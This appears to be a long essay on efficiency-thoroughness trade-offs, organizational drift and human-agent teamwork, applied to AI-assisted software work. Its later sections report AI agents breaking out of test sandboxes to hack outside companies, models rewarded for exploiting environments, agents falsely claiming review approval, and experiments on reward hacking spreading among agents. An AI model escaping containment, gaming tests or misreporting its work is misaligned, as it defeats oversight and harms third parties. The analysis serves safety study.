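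Hollnagel argues that people succeed and fail by taking the same shortcuts. He describes a saw operator who pushed boards past the blade with his fingers instead of a push stick. The operator did this more than 1,500 times over three months before he lost his thumb. His medical example is an oncologist who saw a new patient and 35 others in one day, and scheduled the new patient's chemotherapy without waiting for the final pathology report. The report apparently arrived before the treatment began, but the diagnosis, a different cancer from the one the oncologist had assumed, was in small type on the second page, and nobody noticed it. The patient died after five months of the wrong treatment. The oncologist had presumably scheduled treatment early for other patients who did well.

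Hollnagel concludes from this that making such a trade-off is never wrong in itself, and that people call it wrong only with hindsight. That goes too far, because anyone can compare what a shortcut saves with what it risks before knowing how things turn out. If the push stick took five seconds, the saw operator was risking a hand to save less than two minutes a day, which was a bad trade-off from the start. The Frankfurt controllers, by contrast, save 20 minutes in every busy hour and could not do the job otherwise.

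Some of the time people save also makes them safer. In a passage of the book posted by the blogger mamund (2014), Hollnagel explains that workers never know when an interruption or a new demand will come, so they hurry to build up slack, which they can use to handle the unexpected or to think about how to work better.

### The law of stretched systems

This slack tends not to last. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) cites a law, credited to Hirschhorn, that systems always run at full capacity because people use any improvement or new tool to demand more of them. For example, a manager sees that a new tool has freed up an hour and asks for another hour's output. The law of fluency probably makes this worse, because when skilled staff absorb the extra work without visible trouble, there seems to be room for more.

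Cook and Rasmussen describe a large American hospital that had reached this point. At the end of a routine operation, a nurse called the recovery room to bring patient A over, but it was full. Patient B was there but needed an intensive care bed. Patient C was in that bed, though well enough for an ordinary ward. The ward bed C needed was still occupied by patient D, who was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him. Patient A had to stay in the operating room because D's relative was late. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks. Cook and Rasmussen blame management techniques and information systems that had removed inefficiency, and with it the empty beds that used to absorb a busy day. They add that a full hospital can be good business, since it spreads its fixed costs over more patients.

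This is better read as a tendency, strongest where managers are rewarded for output and nobody is rewarded for slack. It does not hold everywhere, since cities pay fire crews to spend much of their time waiting.

### A reviewer's queue

The simplest queueing model shows how quickly lost slack turns into delay. It assumes one reviewer, code changes that arrive at random moments, and review times that vary randomly around an average. As long as capacity exceeds arrivals, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is:

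mean time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

For a reviewer who can check 10 changes a day, this gives:

| Arrivals per day | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | Half a day |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days |

Going from 8 arrivals to 9.5 adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the wait four times as long.

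If AI quadruples arrivals from 8 to 32 changes a day, the formula no longer applies, because the queue grows by 22 changes every day. To keep up in an eight-hour day, the reviewer would have to cut the average time per change from 48 minutes to under 15. If they still spend 48 minutes on each and want to keep the wait at half a day, they can check only 8 changes a day and must let the other 24 through unread. Real reviewers also hurry when the queue is long, which the model leaves out. The model predicts pressure to take shortcuts, but not which shortcuts reviewers will take.

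The model also illustrates the law of stretched systems. If the company buys the reviewer an AI tool that makes every review four times as fast, with no loss of quality, capacity rises to 40 changes a day, and with 32 arrivals a day the wait drops to an eighth of a day. A manager who was happy with half a day may realize that the reviewer could take 38. The company then gets almost five times the original output with the same half-day wait, but it is more brittle because the reviewer is busy 95% of the time instead of 80%. Before the tool, a 10% rise in arrivals would have lengthened the wait from half a day to about 0.8 days. Now the same rise would bring nearly 42 changes a day, more than the reviewer can handle, and the queue would grow for as long as the rise lasted.

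### Google's plan for four times the code

Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues write in *AI in SRE*, Google's 2026 paper on site reliability engineering, that engineering organizations aim to quadruple the number of code changes. Google wants to support that growth without raising the cost of operations, so it is planning for what the law of stretched systems predicts.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that line-by-line review cannot keep up with four to ten times as much code, and that engineers who attempt it get tired and start rubber-stamping. They give no figures for this, but one would expect it given the queue of code awaiting review. They propose moving the review earlier. Engineers would write a detailed specification with an AI, approve the design, the intent and the safety constraints, and leave the code to machines.

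Reviewing specifications instead of every line of code is a sensible use of scarce attention, since one wrong design can spoil a hundred changes. But an approved specification still describes work-as-imagined. Reading code line by line was one way engineers learned what a system actually did, including things nobody intended. Without it, they would have to learn this from tests and failures.

More frequent changes also make mistakes harder to undo. Teams usually fix a bad release with a rollback, which returns the software to the last version that worked. But a rollback also removes everything added since, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the "Intervening Pull Request Problem". If a team releases 8 changes a day and discovers a fault after half a day, a rollback also removes about 4 later changes. At 32 a day, it removes about 16. If one change in 20 is an urgent repair or a security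 patch, the chance of undoing at least one of these rises from 19% to 56%.

They recommend two ways around this. One is to give each new piece of code a switch, so that engineers can turn it off without touching the rest. The other is to have AI write a quick patch for the fault and leave the other changes in place. The switches work only if somebody has built and tested them beforehand, which illustrates Hollnagel's point that "Efficiency in the future requires thoroughness in the present". The patch is riskier because it is one more AI-written change, made during an outage, when there is least time to check it.

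### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Checking has fallen behind in science as well as in software. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, conducted for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week with AI, though this average includes only those who saved any time, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). They put most of that time back into research, as the law of stretched systems predicts. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

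Checking AI output uses up some of the time that AI saves. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters. About 44% of those surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. Hall warns that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and all of these figures are the scientists' own estimates.

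A growing backlog of hypotheses can be harmless. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not examined the quality of the waiting hypotheses but that many seemed worth considering. A laboratory with forty good ideas is better off than one with ten, even if it can only test five, and an untested hypothesis harms nobody while it waits. In software, however, a tired reviewer can clear the queue by approving everything in it, and the unchecked work then reaches customers. Thoroughness is most at risk where work can be approved without anyone really checking it.

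### What happened to software quality

DORA's *2025 state of ai assisted software development* (2025), a survey report from a Google research program, found that teams using more AI delivered software faster but less stably. RedMonk (2025) noted that AI use had also been linked to instability the year before, but to slower rather than faster delivery. DORA compares people who are alike in other respects, but it relies on what they report and can't rule out that teams with unstable software adopt AI sooner.

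By autumn 2026, other companies had begun to see the volume that Google was planning for. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the increase led Spotify to review its quality controls and change its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, describes a JetBrains report in which teams complained of pressure on reviews and worried about reliability. The largest dataset comes from Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who analyzed 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, argues that developers now produce code faster than they can read it, and cites Chen and Stratton's figures in support.

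The time savings may be shrinking too. In a yearly survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. Employers may now expect the extra output, so it no longer feels like time saved. Developers may also have forgotten how long the work used to take. The survey results are consistent with either explanation.

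The most encouraging data on AI-assisted development comes from CircleCI, a company that sells automated testing. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) summarizes the company's data from more than 22 million automated runs in August 2026. The success rate on main branches, the shared versions of the code that teams release from, had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken branches sooner. Teams were also running more checks per change. But most teams still weren't delivering faster, because unfinished work was piling up.

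This is evidence that teams can adapt, and it is newer than DORA's. But CircleCI measures whether code passes its automated checks, while DORA asks about problems after release. Code can pass every test and still fail in use, especially if the tests are weak.

None of this shows directly whether reviewers have become less careful. A company could find out by planting known faults in some changes and counting how many its reviewers catch at 8 changes a day and at 32. A week of this would be more informative than another survey, though the company would need to remove the faults before release.

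### Can AI do the checking too?

One reply is that AI can also do the checking. If a careful review takes a minute and costs a few cents, nobody has to choose between efficiency and thoroughness. CircleCI's figures give this some support, since the teams they cover increased both their output and their checks.

The reply is strongest where a computer can check the answer. A program can verify a mathematical proof or confirm that a function returns the right result, and an AI can run such checks all night. The reply is weaker where checking the answer requires evidence from outside the computer. Codreanu's example is a predicted protein function, which a laboratory has to test in a living system. Many questions about software also require outside evidence, such as whether customers will understand a new refund button.

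Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google say companies must isolate the AI agent that writes the code from the agent that writes the tests or reviews the result, because programmers' tests tend to repeat their own mistakes. A programmer who believes that refunds expire after 30 days will write code that rejects a refund on day 31 and a test that expects the rejection. The test will pass even if the real limit is 60 days. A tester who has never seen the code might read the requirement correctly.

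The rule is sound, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues report no results from it. It also requires only separate agents, not different models. Copies of one model tend to share the same gaps, and even different models will fail together if someone wrote 30 days in the specification by mistake. Kumar and colleagues found that AI judges can make work worse when they do not see the requirements, so the tester can't ignore the specification either.

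Speeding up work can let more faults through even when testing improves. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty. At 8 changes a day, a human reviewer who misses a fifth of the faults lets 16 through in 100 working days. At 32 changes a day, an AI tester that misses only a tenth lets 32 through. The risk per change has halved, but customers encounter twice as many faults because there are four times as many changes. If a quarter of the faults come from a misunderstanding that the writing agent and the testing agent share, the tester misses all of these and a tenth of the rest, so 104 faults get through.

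When AI does the checking, someone still has to decide how much checking to do. Hollnagel wrote in 2009, in a passage that mamund posted, that machines can make the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off only if designers build it in, and that they then make it by algorithm rather than by rule of thumb. That was a fair description of software at the time. Designers do still set limits. Google, for example, gives the agents that investigate its alerts about two minutes because delay is harmful. But today's agents also decide for themselves when they have checked enough. In the Transluce study of coding sessions, some agents claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work when it had not, which is a false version of "it's been checked earlier by someone else".

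AI can make thorough work much faster, but the company still has to set aside time for it. If it uses all the time saved to produce more output, the reviewer will again have too much to check.

### Where to be thorough

Hollnagel did not want everyone to be thorough all the time, because he thought this would ruin productivity without necessarily making anyone safer. In another passage posted by mamund, he suggests insisting on thoroughness at handovers between parts of a system when those handovers are known to be critical to both safety and productivity.

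For the reviewer with 32 changes a day, this could mean reading the 8 that affect payments, permissions or the connections between services, and leaving the other 24 to automated checks. That is better than skimming all 32, but the sorting can go wrong because a change that looks routine can break another part of the system, just as a late ride home held up an operating room.

A spot check would help. Each day the reviewer could pick one of the 24 non-critical changes at random and review it as carefully as the critical ones. After 100 days they would know roughly how often the automated checks miss something and whether the sorting works. By the queueing formula, a ninth daily review would lengthen the average wait from half a day to a full day. Critical changes would wait longer too, so the spot check will probably be the first thing dropped when a deadline approaches.

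## How do organizations that depend on AI drift into failure?

If a reviewer skips the daily spot checks during a busy week, probably nothing goes wrong, which makes them easier to skip again. Safety researchers call this slow movement toward an accident *drift*. Their main accounts of drift come from spaceflight, industry, the military and aviation, and predate AI agents.

### Challenger and the O-rings

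The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in a booster rocket, past a rubber seal called an O-ring and its backup. The joints were designed so that gas would never damage the seals, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten 0.053 inches into an O-ring.

The engineers ran tests, found that a seal would still hold after losing 0.095 inches, and concluded that the damage was an acceptable risk. From then on they compared new damage with that limit instead of the original standard, which allowed no damage. In 1985 gas burned through a seal and reached its backup. Managers placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for every flight that followed. On the evening before the last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the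 boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called the process *normalization of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because nothing bad has followed from them yet. She argued that managers mostly followed NASA's rules, documented each risk they accepted and sincerely thought the shuttle was safe to fly, although many people believed they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. Kroll and colleagues treat the case as a failure to combine knowledge, since people on several teams at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk.

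The safe flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle program. Even if each launch had a 1 in 25 chance of being fatal, NASA would have had a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Vaughan explains how people come to accept a risk, and Jens Rasmussen explained in a 1997 paper why they keep moving toward it. He pictured an organization's work as a point that wanders within three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organization, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do things to avoid overload. Both move the work toward the safety boundary. Managers see costs every month and staff feel tired every evening, but nobody feels how close the work is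 to an accident.

Backups make the boundary even harder to see. Suppose a plant faces ten hazards a year and has three independent safeguards, each of which stops 90% of them. One hazard in 1,000 gets past all three, so the plant can expect an accident about once a century. If one department drops its safeguard, the plant can expect one every ten years. The department will probably see several years without an accident and conclude that the safeguard was unnecessary. If a second department then drops its safeguard, the plant can expect an accident every year, although each department gave up only one safeguard.

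Rasmussen doubted that campaigns for more careful work would last, because the pressures remain. He wanted organizations to make the boundary visible and to let people practice working near it.

### Snook's practical drift

On April 14, 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Scott Snook, an army officer who studied organizations, examined the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). The rules barred all aircraft from the zone until fighters had searched it, but helicopter crews had long entered before the search because their missions required it. The fighter pilots didn't expect them there, and the crew of a radar plane responsible for the area did not intervene.

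Snook called this *practical drift*, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Each unit adapts the rules to its own work, which does little harm as long as the units seldom depend on one another. But each unit also assumes that the others still follow the written rules, and that assumption can be fatal when the units suddenly depend on one another, as they did that morning.

Snook's account applies to companies that assemble an AI system from parts run by different teams. The team that runs an agent may relax its checks because a security team monitors the network. The security team may ignore traffic from the agent because it believes the agent's team approves every action. Each team could defend its decision, and neither would find the problem by auditing itself.

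### Dekker's five features

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, brought these ideas together in *Drift into Failure* (2011). He described five features of drift:

- *Scarcity and competition* put the organization under pressure to save time and money.
- *Small steps* take it away from its old standard, each differing little from the one before.
- *Sensitivity to starting conditions* lets a minor early decision have large effects years later.
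- *Unruly technology* behaves in ways its designers did not foresee.
- *The protective structure contributes*, because regulators, auditors and safety departments approve the steps.

Dekker's best-known example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in 2000 and killed all 88 people aboard. A screw that moved part of the tail had worn out for lack of grease, and the design had no backup if its threads failed. Between 1985 and 1996, the airline had increased the time between greasings from about 700 flight hours to about 2,550, in several steps that the regulator accepted.

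The last feature is the least obvious and probably the most useful. Organizations worried about drift usually add a committee or an audit. But if the auditors compare this year's practice with last year's, they will see only a small change and approve it. They would see how far practice has drifted in total if they compared it with the original standard.

### Can anyone see drift before the accident?

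All of these accounts work backwards from a disaster. A large organization makes hundreds of small exceptions a year, so an investigator who knows the outcome can always pick out the ones that led to it. If the shuttles had flown safely until they retired, the same O-ring tests might have become an example of engineers learning what their design could tolerate. A theory that fits every organization, whether or not it has had an accident, gives a manager no guidance.

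Defenders of the theory can reply that drift leaves signs people can look for in advance. For example, staff repeatedly make exceptions to the same rule, or temporary waivers have no end date. Someone moves a warning to a less serious category without new evidence, or raises a limit to just above the latest bad result. NASA had documented its launch waivers months before the Challenger accident.

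The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the signs have to be counted before the outcome is known. Researchers could score fifty companies on their waivers and reclassified warnings, then wait to see whether the high scorers have serious incidents more often. The classic accounts don't rest on a test like this, so they are more useful for deciding where a company should look than for predicting what will happen to it.

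Three conditions help to distinguish drift from other problems in a single case: the organization had a standard, people noticed a departure from it, and they accepted the departure because earlier ones had done no harm. If nobody noticed the departure, the problem is detection, and if people changed the standard because of good new evidence, they were learning.

### Small permissions

Writers on software security began applying Vaughan's concept to AI agents in late 2025. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger (Embrace The Red), uses it to describe growing over-reliance on language models' output, especially in agents. Rehberger considers the models unreliable and untrusted parts of any system, so a run of good answers does not justify removing the controls around them. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, had been worrying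 about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. He asked whether anyone would care about the danger before it caused a headline-grabbing economic loss.

A company could drift into failure without making any decision that looks careless. Suppose its coding agent has to ask before running any command. An engineer approves 400 requests in a month, finds nothing wrong with any of them, and then lets the agent run tests without asking. Later, a colleague lets it delete temporary files. During an outage, somebody gives it access to the live customer database, and nobody removes that access afterwards. The night shift silences an alert that fires when the agent contacts an unfamiliar address, because the last 60 alerts were all caused by harmless downloads.

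Some of this is learning, since the 400 requests are decent evidence about running tests, and a bad test run is easy to undo. But they provide no evidence about the customer database, because none of them involved it. The company could require a reason and an expiry date for each new permission, so that someone has to renew the database access deliberately. It should also reconsider permissions whenever it changes models, because a new model will usually inherit the old one's permissions, even though the clean month is evidence only about the old one.

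### OpenAI's early warnings

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents collaborated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack to get the answers to their test, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, doing much of this within 13 hours, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

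OpenAI had several chances to step in. Jackson and Ford give most of the dates, and *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes how staff responded to the June alert.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The evaluation continued |
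| June 27 | An alert about suspicious activity, which responders traced to the message board | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
| July 5 | An outage of the software the agents used as a message board | The outage triggered a security incident |
| July 11 | Nothing yet, as agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI needed about another week to work out what was going on |

Some employees had also complained about monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that two of them emailed top executives months before the breach. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

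This is the best candidate for drift among the 2026 cases. OpenAI's standard was that agents would have no internet access, but its staff saw agents violate it and, under pressure to release, let the work continue. It is less clear why they did. The team that saw the agents in May may never have told the on-call staff who handled the alert in June. In that case, each group misjudged a warning that was new to it, and OpenAI's problem was poor communication. If the June responders knew about the message board and dismissed it because it had been harmless for a month, that would be what Vaughan calls normalization of deviance. Their notes from June 27 would probably show which explanation is right.

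*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers only June 26 to July 13, so it leaves out the decision in May. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied what the agents did, not why the staff let them continue. OpenAI concedes that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That qualification is too generous for the May warning, because nobody needed hindsight to know that agents without permission to use the internet should not be using it.

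OpenAI's training may also have taught the agents to get around restrictions. Sabin reports that in one training run agents increasingly learned to exploit their environment when their proper tools didn't work, and that some were rewarded for it. One copied the program it was supposed to recreate and got full credit. As at NASA, a departure that ended well made the next one more likely, but here the reward reinforced the behavior automatically, without an engineer having to judge it acceptable.

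### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in exercises built by one outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

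Anthropic's staff apparently did not know about these connections, so they could not have come to accept them as normal. They found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth because the search had left some transcripts out. They then scanned a broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is a configuration error combined with poor detection, and treating it as drift would lead Anthropic to the wrong fix. The company needs to test whether its partners' environments are isolated. It has since set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

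The models' behavior is a harder case. Anthropic found that in the incidents Claude explained away signs that it was on the real internet and was willing to cause harm to finish its task. The company had already described milder forms of both problems when it released earlier models. One model had talked itself into fixing prices in a simulated business, and another had searched a computer for users' passwords and keys. A critic could say that Anthropic saw warning signs, published them and grew used to them. But the company also came to view the incidents more seriously, which is the opposite of drift. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, and in September it called them misalignment and said that its first explanation had relied too much on what Claude claimed to believe.

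Claude's own reasoning resembled drift more closely. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In the worst one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model kept interpreting what it saw as part of a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same outputs to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without the history, they were much more likely to recognize a real system. Vaughan's engineers also interpreted each new piece of damage in light of what they had already accepted. However, the engineers believed that the shuttle was safe, whereas Mythos 5 kept attacking even when Anthropic made it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's belief that it was in a simulation may have been more of an excuse than a cause. Either way, the test with fresh copies suggests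 a simple precaution: having someone who doesn't know the history judge each warning on its own.

In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so the incident was neither drift nor a mistake in the settings. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. The published accounts of the Meta and Google cases contain too little about earlier warnings to support a claim of drift.

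So many laboratories had similar incidents within a year that the incidents probably share a cause. The most likely cause is that models became much better at hacking. Gaps in test environments did little harm until models could exploit them. In Rasmussen's model, the safety boundary moved toward the laboratories while their practices stayed the same. Dekker's concept of unruly technology is similar, but the classic accounts of drift mostly describe people relaxing a standard, whereas a laboratory can get into the same danger by keeping its standard unchanged as models improve.

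### How the laboratories responded

OpenAI's later conduct is evidence against continued drift. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In June, on-call staff had let an evaluation run after a comparable warning. OpenAI's frontier training now has no live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. The company also planned to centralize its incident response, which should help if the May and June teams never shared what they saw. But OpenAI reacted this strongly two months after a public scandal. A better test will be whether it reacts the same way after a quiet year, when a pause is just as disruptive and the breach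 is no longer fresh.

In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Anthropic an outside opinion on the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

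This finding is about risk, not drift, but it identifies a way Anthropic could drift. An argument based on models' limited capability weakens as models become more capable. If Anthropic reaches the same verdict next year with the same safeguards, it will need a different argument.

Outsiders can also look for drift in two other documents. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low", and the 2026 report rated it "low". The two reports differ in scope, so the change may mean little. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, although METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low. A disputed threshold doesn't prove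 drift, but if Anthropic moved the threshold without new evidence each time a model approached it, that would be one sign of drift.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

In a company that runs many agents, the agents might normalize deviance. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code could not pass it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognizes the test and returns the answer it expects. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or stop and report the problem.

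In many experiments, agents could also read a record of what their teammates had submitted, with each entry labeled accepted or rejected. These results come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
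| A cheat reviewed by another AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The effect varied across other models. One accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials that showed it an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors. The code was unlabeled, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

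This resembles what happened at NASA in one respect. Vaid thinks the "accepted" label works as permission, much as a signed waiver did for shuttle engineers, because it shows agents what the group tolerates regardless of the written rule. One result supports this well. Telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, although they had seen nobody else do it. But the record also shows agents how to cheat, and Vaid acknowledges that this may explain why many copied even rejected cheats.

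The differences from human normalization are larger. NASA's engineers ran tests before they accepted O-ring damage, and they believed they were following the rules. Most of Vaid's agents needed only a single example to break a rule in their instructions. The agents also didn't learn from a long run of harmless exceptions, which is the core of Vaughan's idea. They were mostly imitating a colleague whose work had passed, so "contagion" is a more accurate word than "drift".

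The habit also faded easily. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had begun with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. A company can start a new agent with a clean record, which a hospital can't do with nurses who remember a shortcut. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting a cheat from a shared record stops it from spreading, and all the experiments used programming problems with one faulty test.

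Honest agents could help much more by warning their team before the system accepted a cheat. After a teammate warned the group about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after the work passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the system accepts anything. This is sound advice for companies whose agents share code or notes. It would also have helped at NASA, where engineers objected on the last evening to a risk that their organization had accepted for years.

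## What makes an AI agent a good team member?

When one of Vaid's agents warned its teammates about the faulty test early enough, most of them stayed honest. People who work together expect such warnings from one another without having to ask. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, set out what a machine would have to do before people could expect the same from it. They started from *joint activity*, in which several people coordinate an extended set of actions, and named four requirements:

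- *An agreement to work together*, which they call the Basic Compact. It is usually unspoken. Each person sets aside some short-term goals of their own, helps to clear up misunderstandings and tells the others before dropping out. A driver rushing someone to hospital turns on the hazard lights to show that they have stopped driving predictably.
- *Mutual predictability.* People can plan their own actions only if they have a fair idea of what the others will do. Teams learn this from long experience together, and offices with high staff turnover rely on fixed procedures instead.
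- *Mutual directability.* Each person can change what the others are doing when conditions or priorities change.
- *Common ground*, the shared and continually updated knowledge that lets members of a team coordinate.

Common ground takes work to maintain. During an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. Although everyone could see the display, the brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so he called him to make sure.

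### The ten challenges

Klein and colleagues turned these requirements into ten challenges for designers. Any score for today's language-model agents is partly a judgment, because an agent's tools and instructions matter as much as its model, but a rough scorecard looks like this:

| Group | Challenge | How well today's agents meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Accept shared goals and a role, and give notice when unable to continue | Partly |
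| Agreement | Negotiate goals when the situation changes | Partly |
| Agreement | Treat plans as tentative and open to others' changes | Mostly |
| Understanding | Model teammates' intentions and difficulties | Partly |
| Understanding | Be predictable, and predict others | Poorly |
| Understanding | Make status and intentions obvious | Partly |
| Understanding | Interpret teammates' signals | Well in writing, poorly otherwise |
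| Control | Accept direction | Mostly |
| Effort | Direct teammates' attention to what matters | Poorly |
| Effort | Keep the cost of coordination down | Poorly |

Since 2004, AI agents have changed most in how they handle language. Klein and colleagues thought that future agents might join a team the way a young child or a novice does, taking words literally and missing nuance. Today's agents understand an instruction like "make this less alarming for the board", and they can discuss a plan and revise it. They are worse at picking up signals that nobody writes down. For example, a colleague in the room could probably tell whether an engineer who has gone quiet for ten minutes is concentrating or lost.

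Agents also readily accept goals and roles, but giving notice when something has gone wrong is a harder part of the agreement to keep. The coding agents that misreported their success failed to give notice, and so did the Claude models that worked around restrictions. When a task is blocked, the team needs to know so that it can discuss its goals again.

Klein and colleagues noticed that making agents more adaptable can make them harder to predict, and that people may then be reluctant to adapt to them. This complicates using AI to supply adaptive capacity, since an agent that invents a new response will surprise its colleagues. People surprise each other too. For example, staff at Mackay Memorial had not planned to open the shower rooms, but other staff could see it happening and send patients there. Colleagues need to know more about what an agent is doing when it has more freedom to improvise.

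Directability has improved a great deal because users can now interrupt an agent mid-task and redirect it in plain English. But words don't always work, as Anthropic found when it tried to make clear to Mythos 5 that its target was real. Klein and colleagues favored *policies*, limits that people can change at any time and that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, and permissions now serve this purpose.

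The last two challenges are about people's time. Designers usually set a machine's alarm to go off at a fixed threshold, which tends to be too early or too late. Suppose an agent warns an engineer when a disk is 80% full. If the disk fills by 1% a day, the engineer has 20 days and the warning is a nuisance. If it fills by 1% a minute, the engineer has 20 minutes and the warning should have come sooner. A good colleague would consider how fast the disk was filling and what else the engineer was doing.

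An agent can write updates with almost no effort, but people read no faster than before. If six agents each post a 200-word update every ten minutes, an engineer who reads 240 words a minute will spend half their time reading them.

### Designing for interdependence

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) reduced being a good team player to two properties. *Observability* means that people can see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and *directability* means that they can easily redirect it when they see a need to. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) added predictability and developed a method for deciding how much of each property a job requires.

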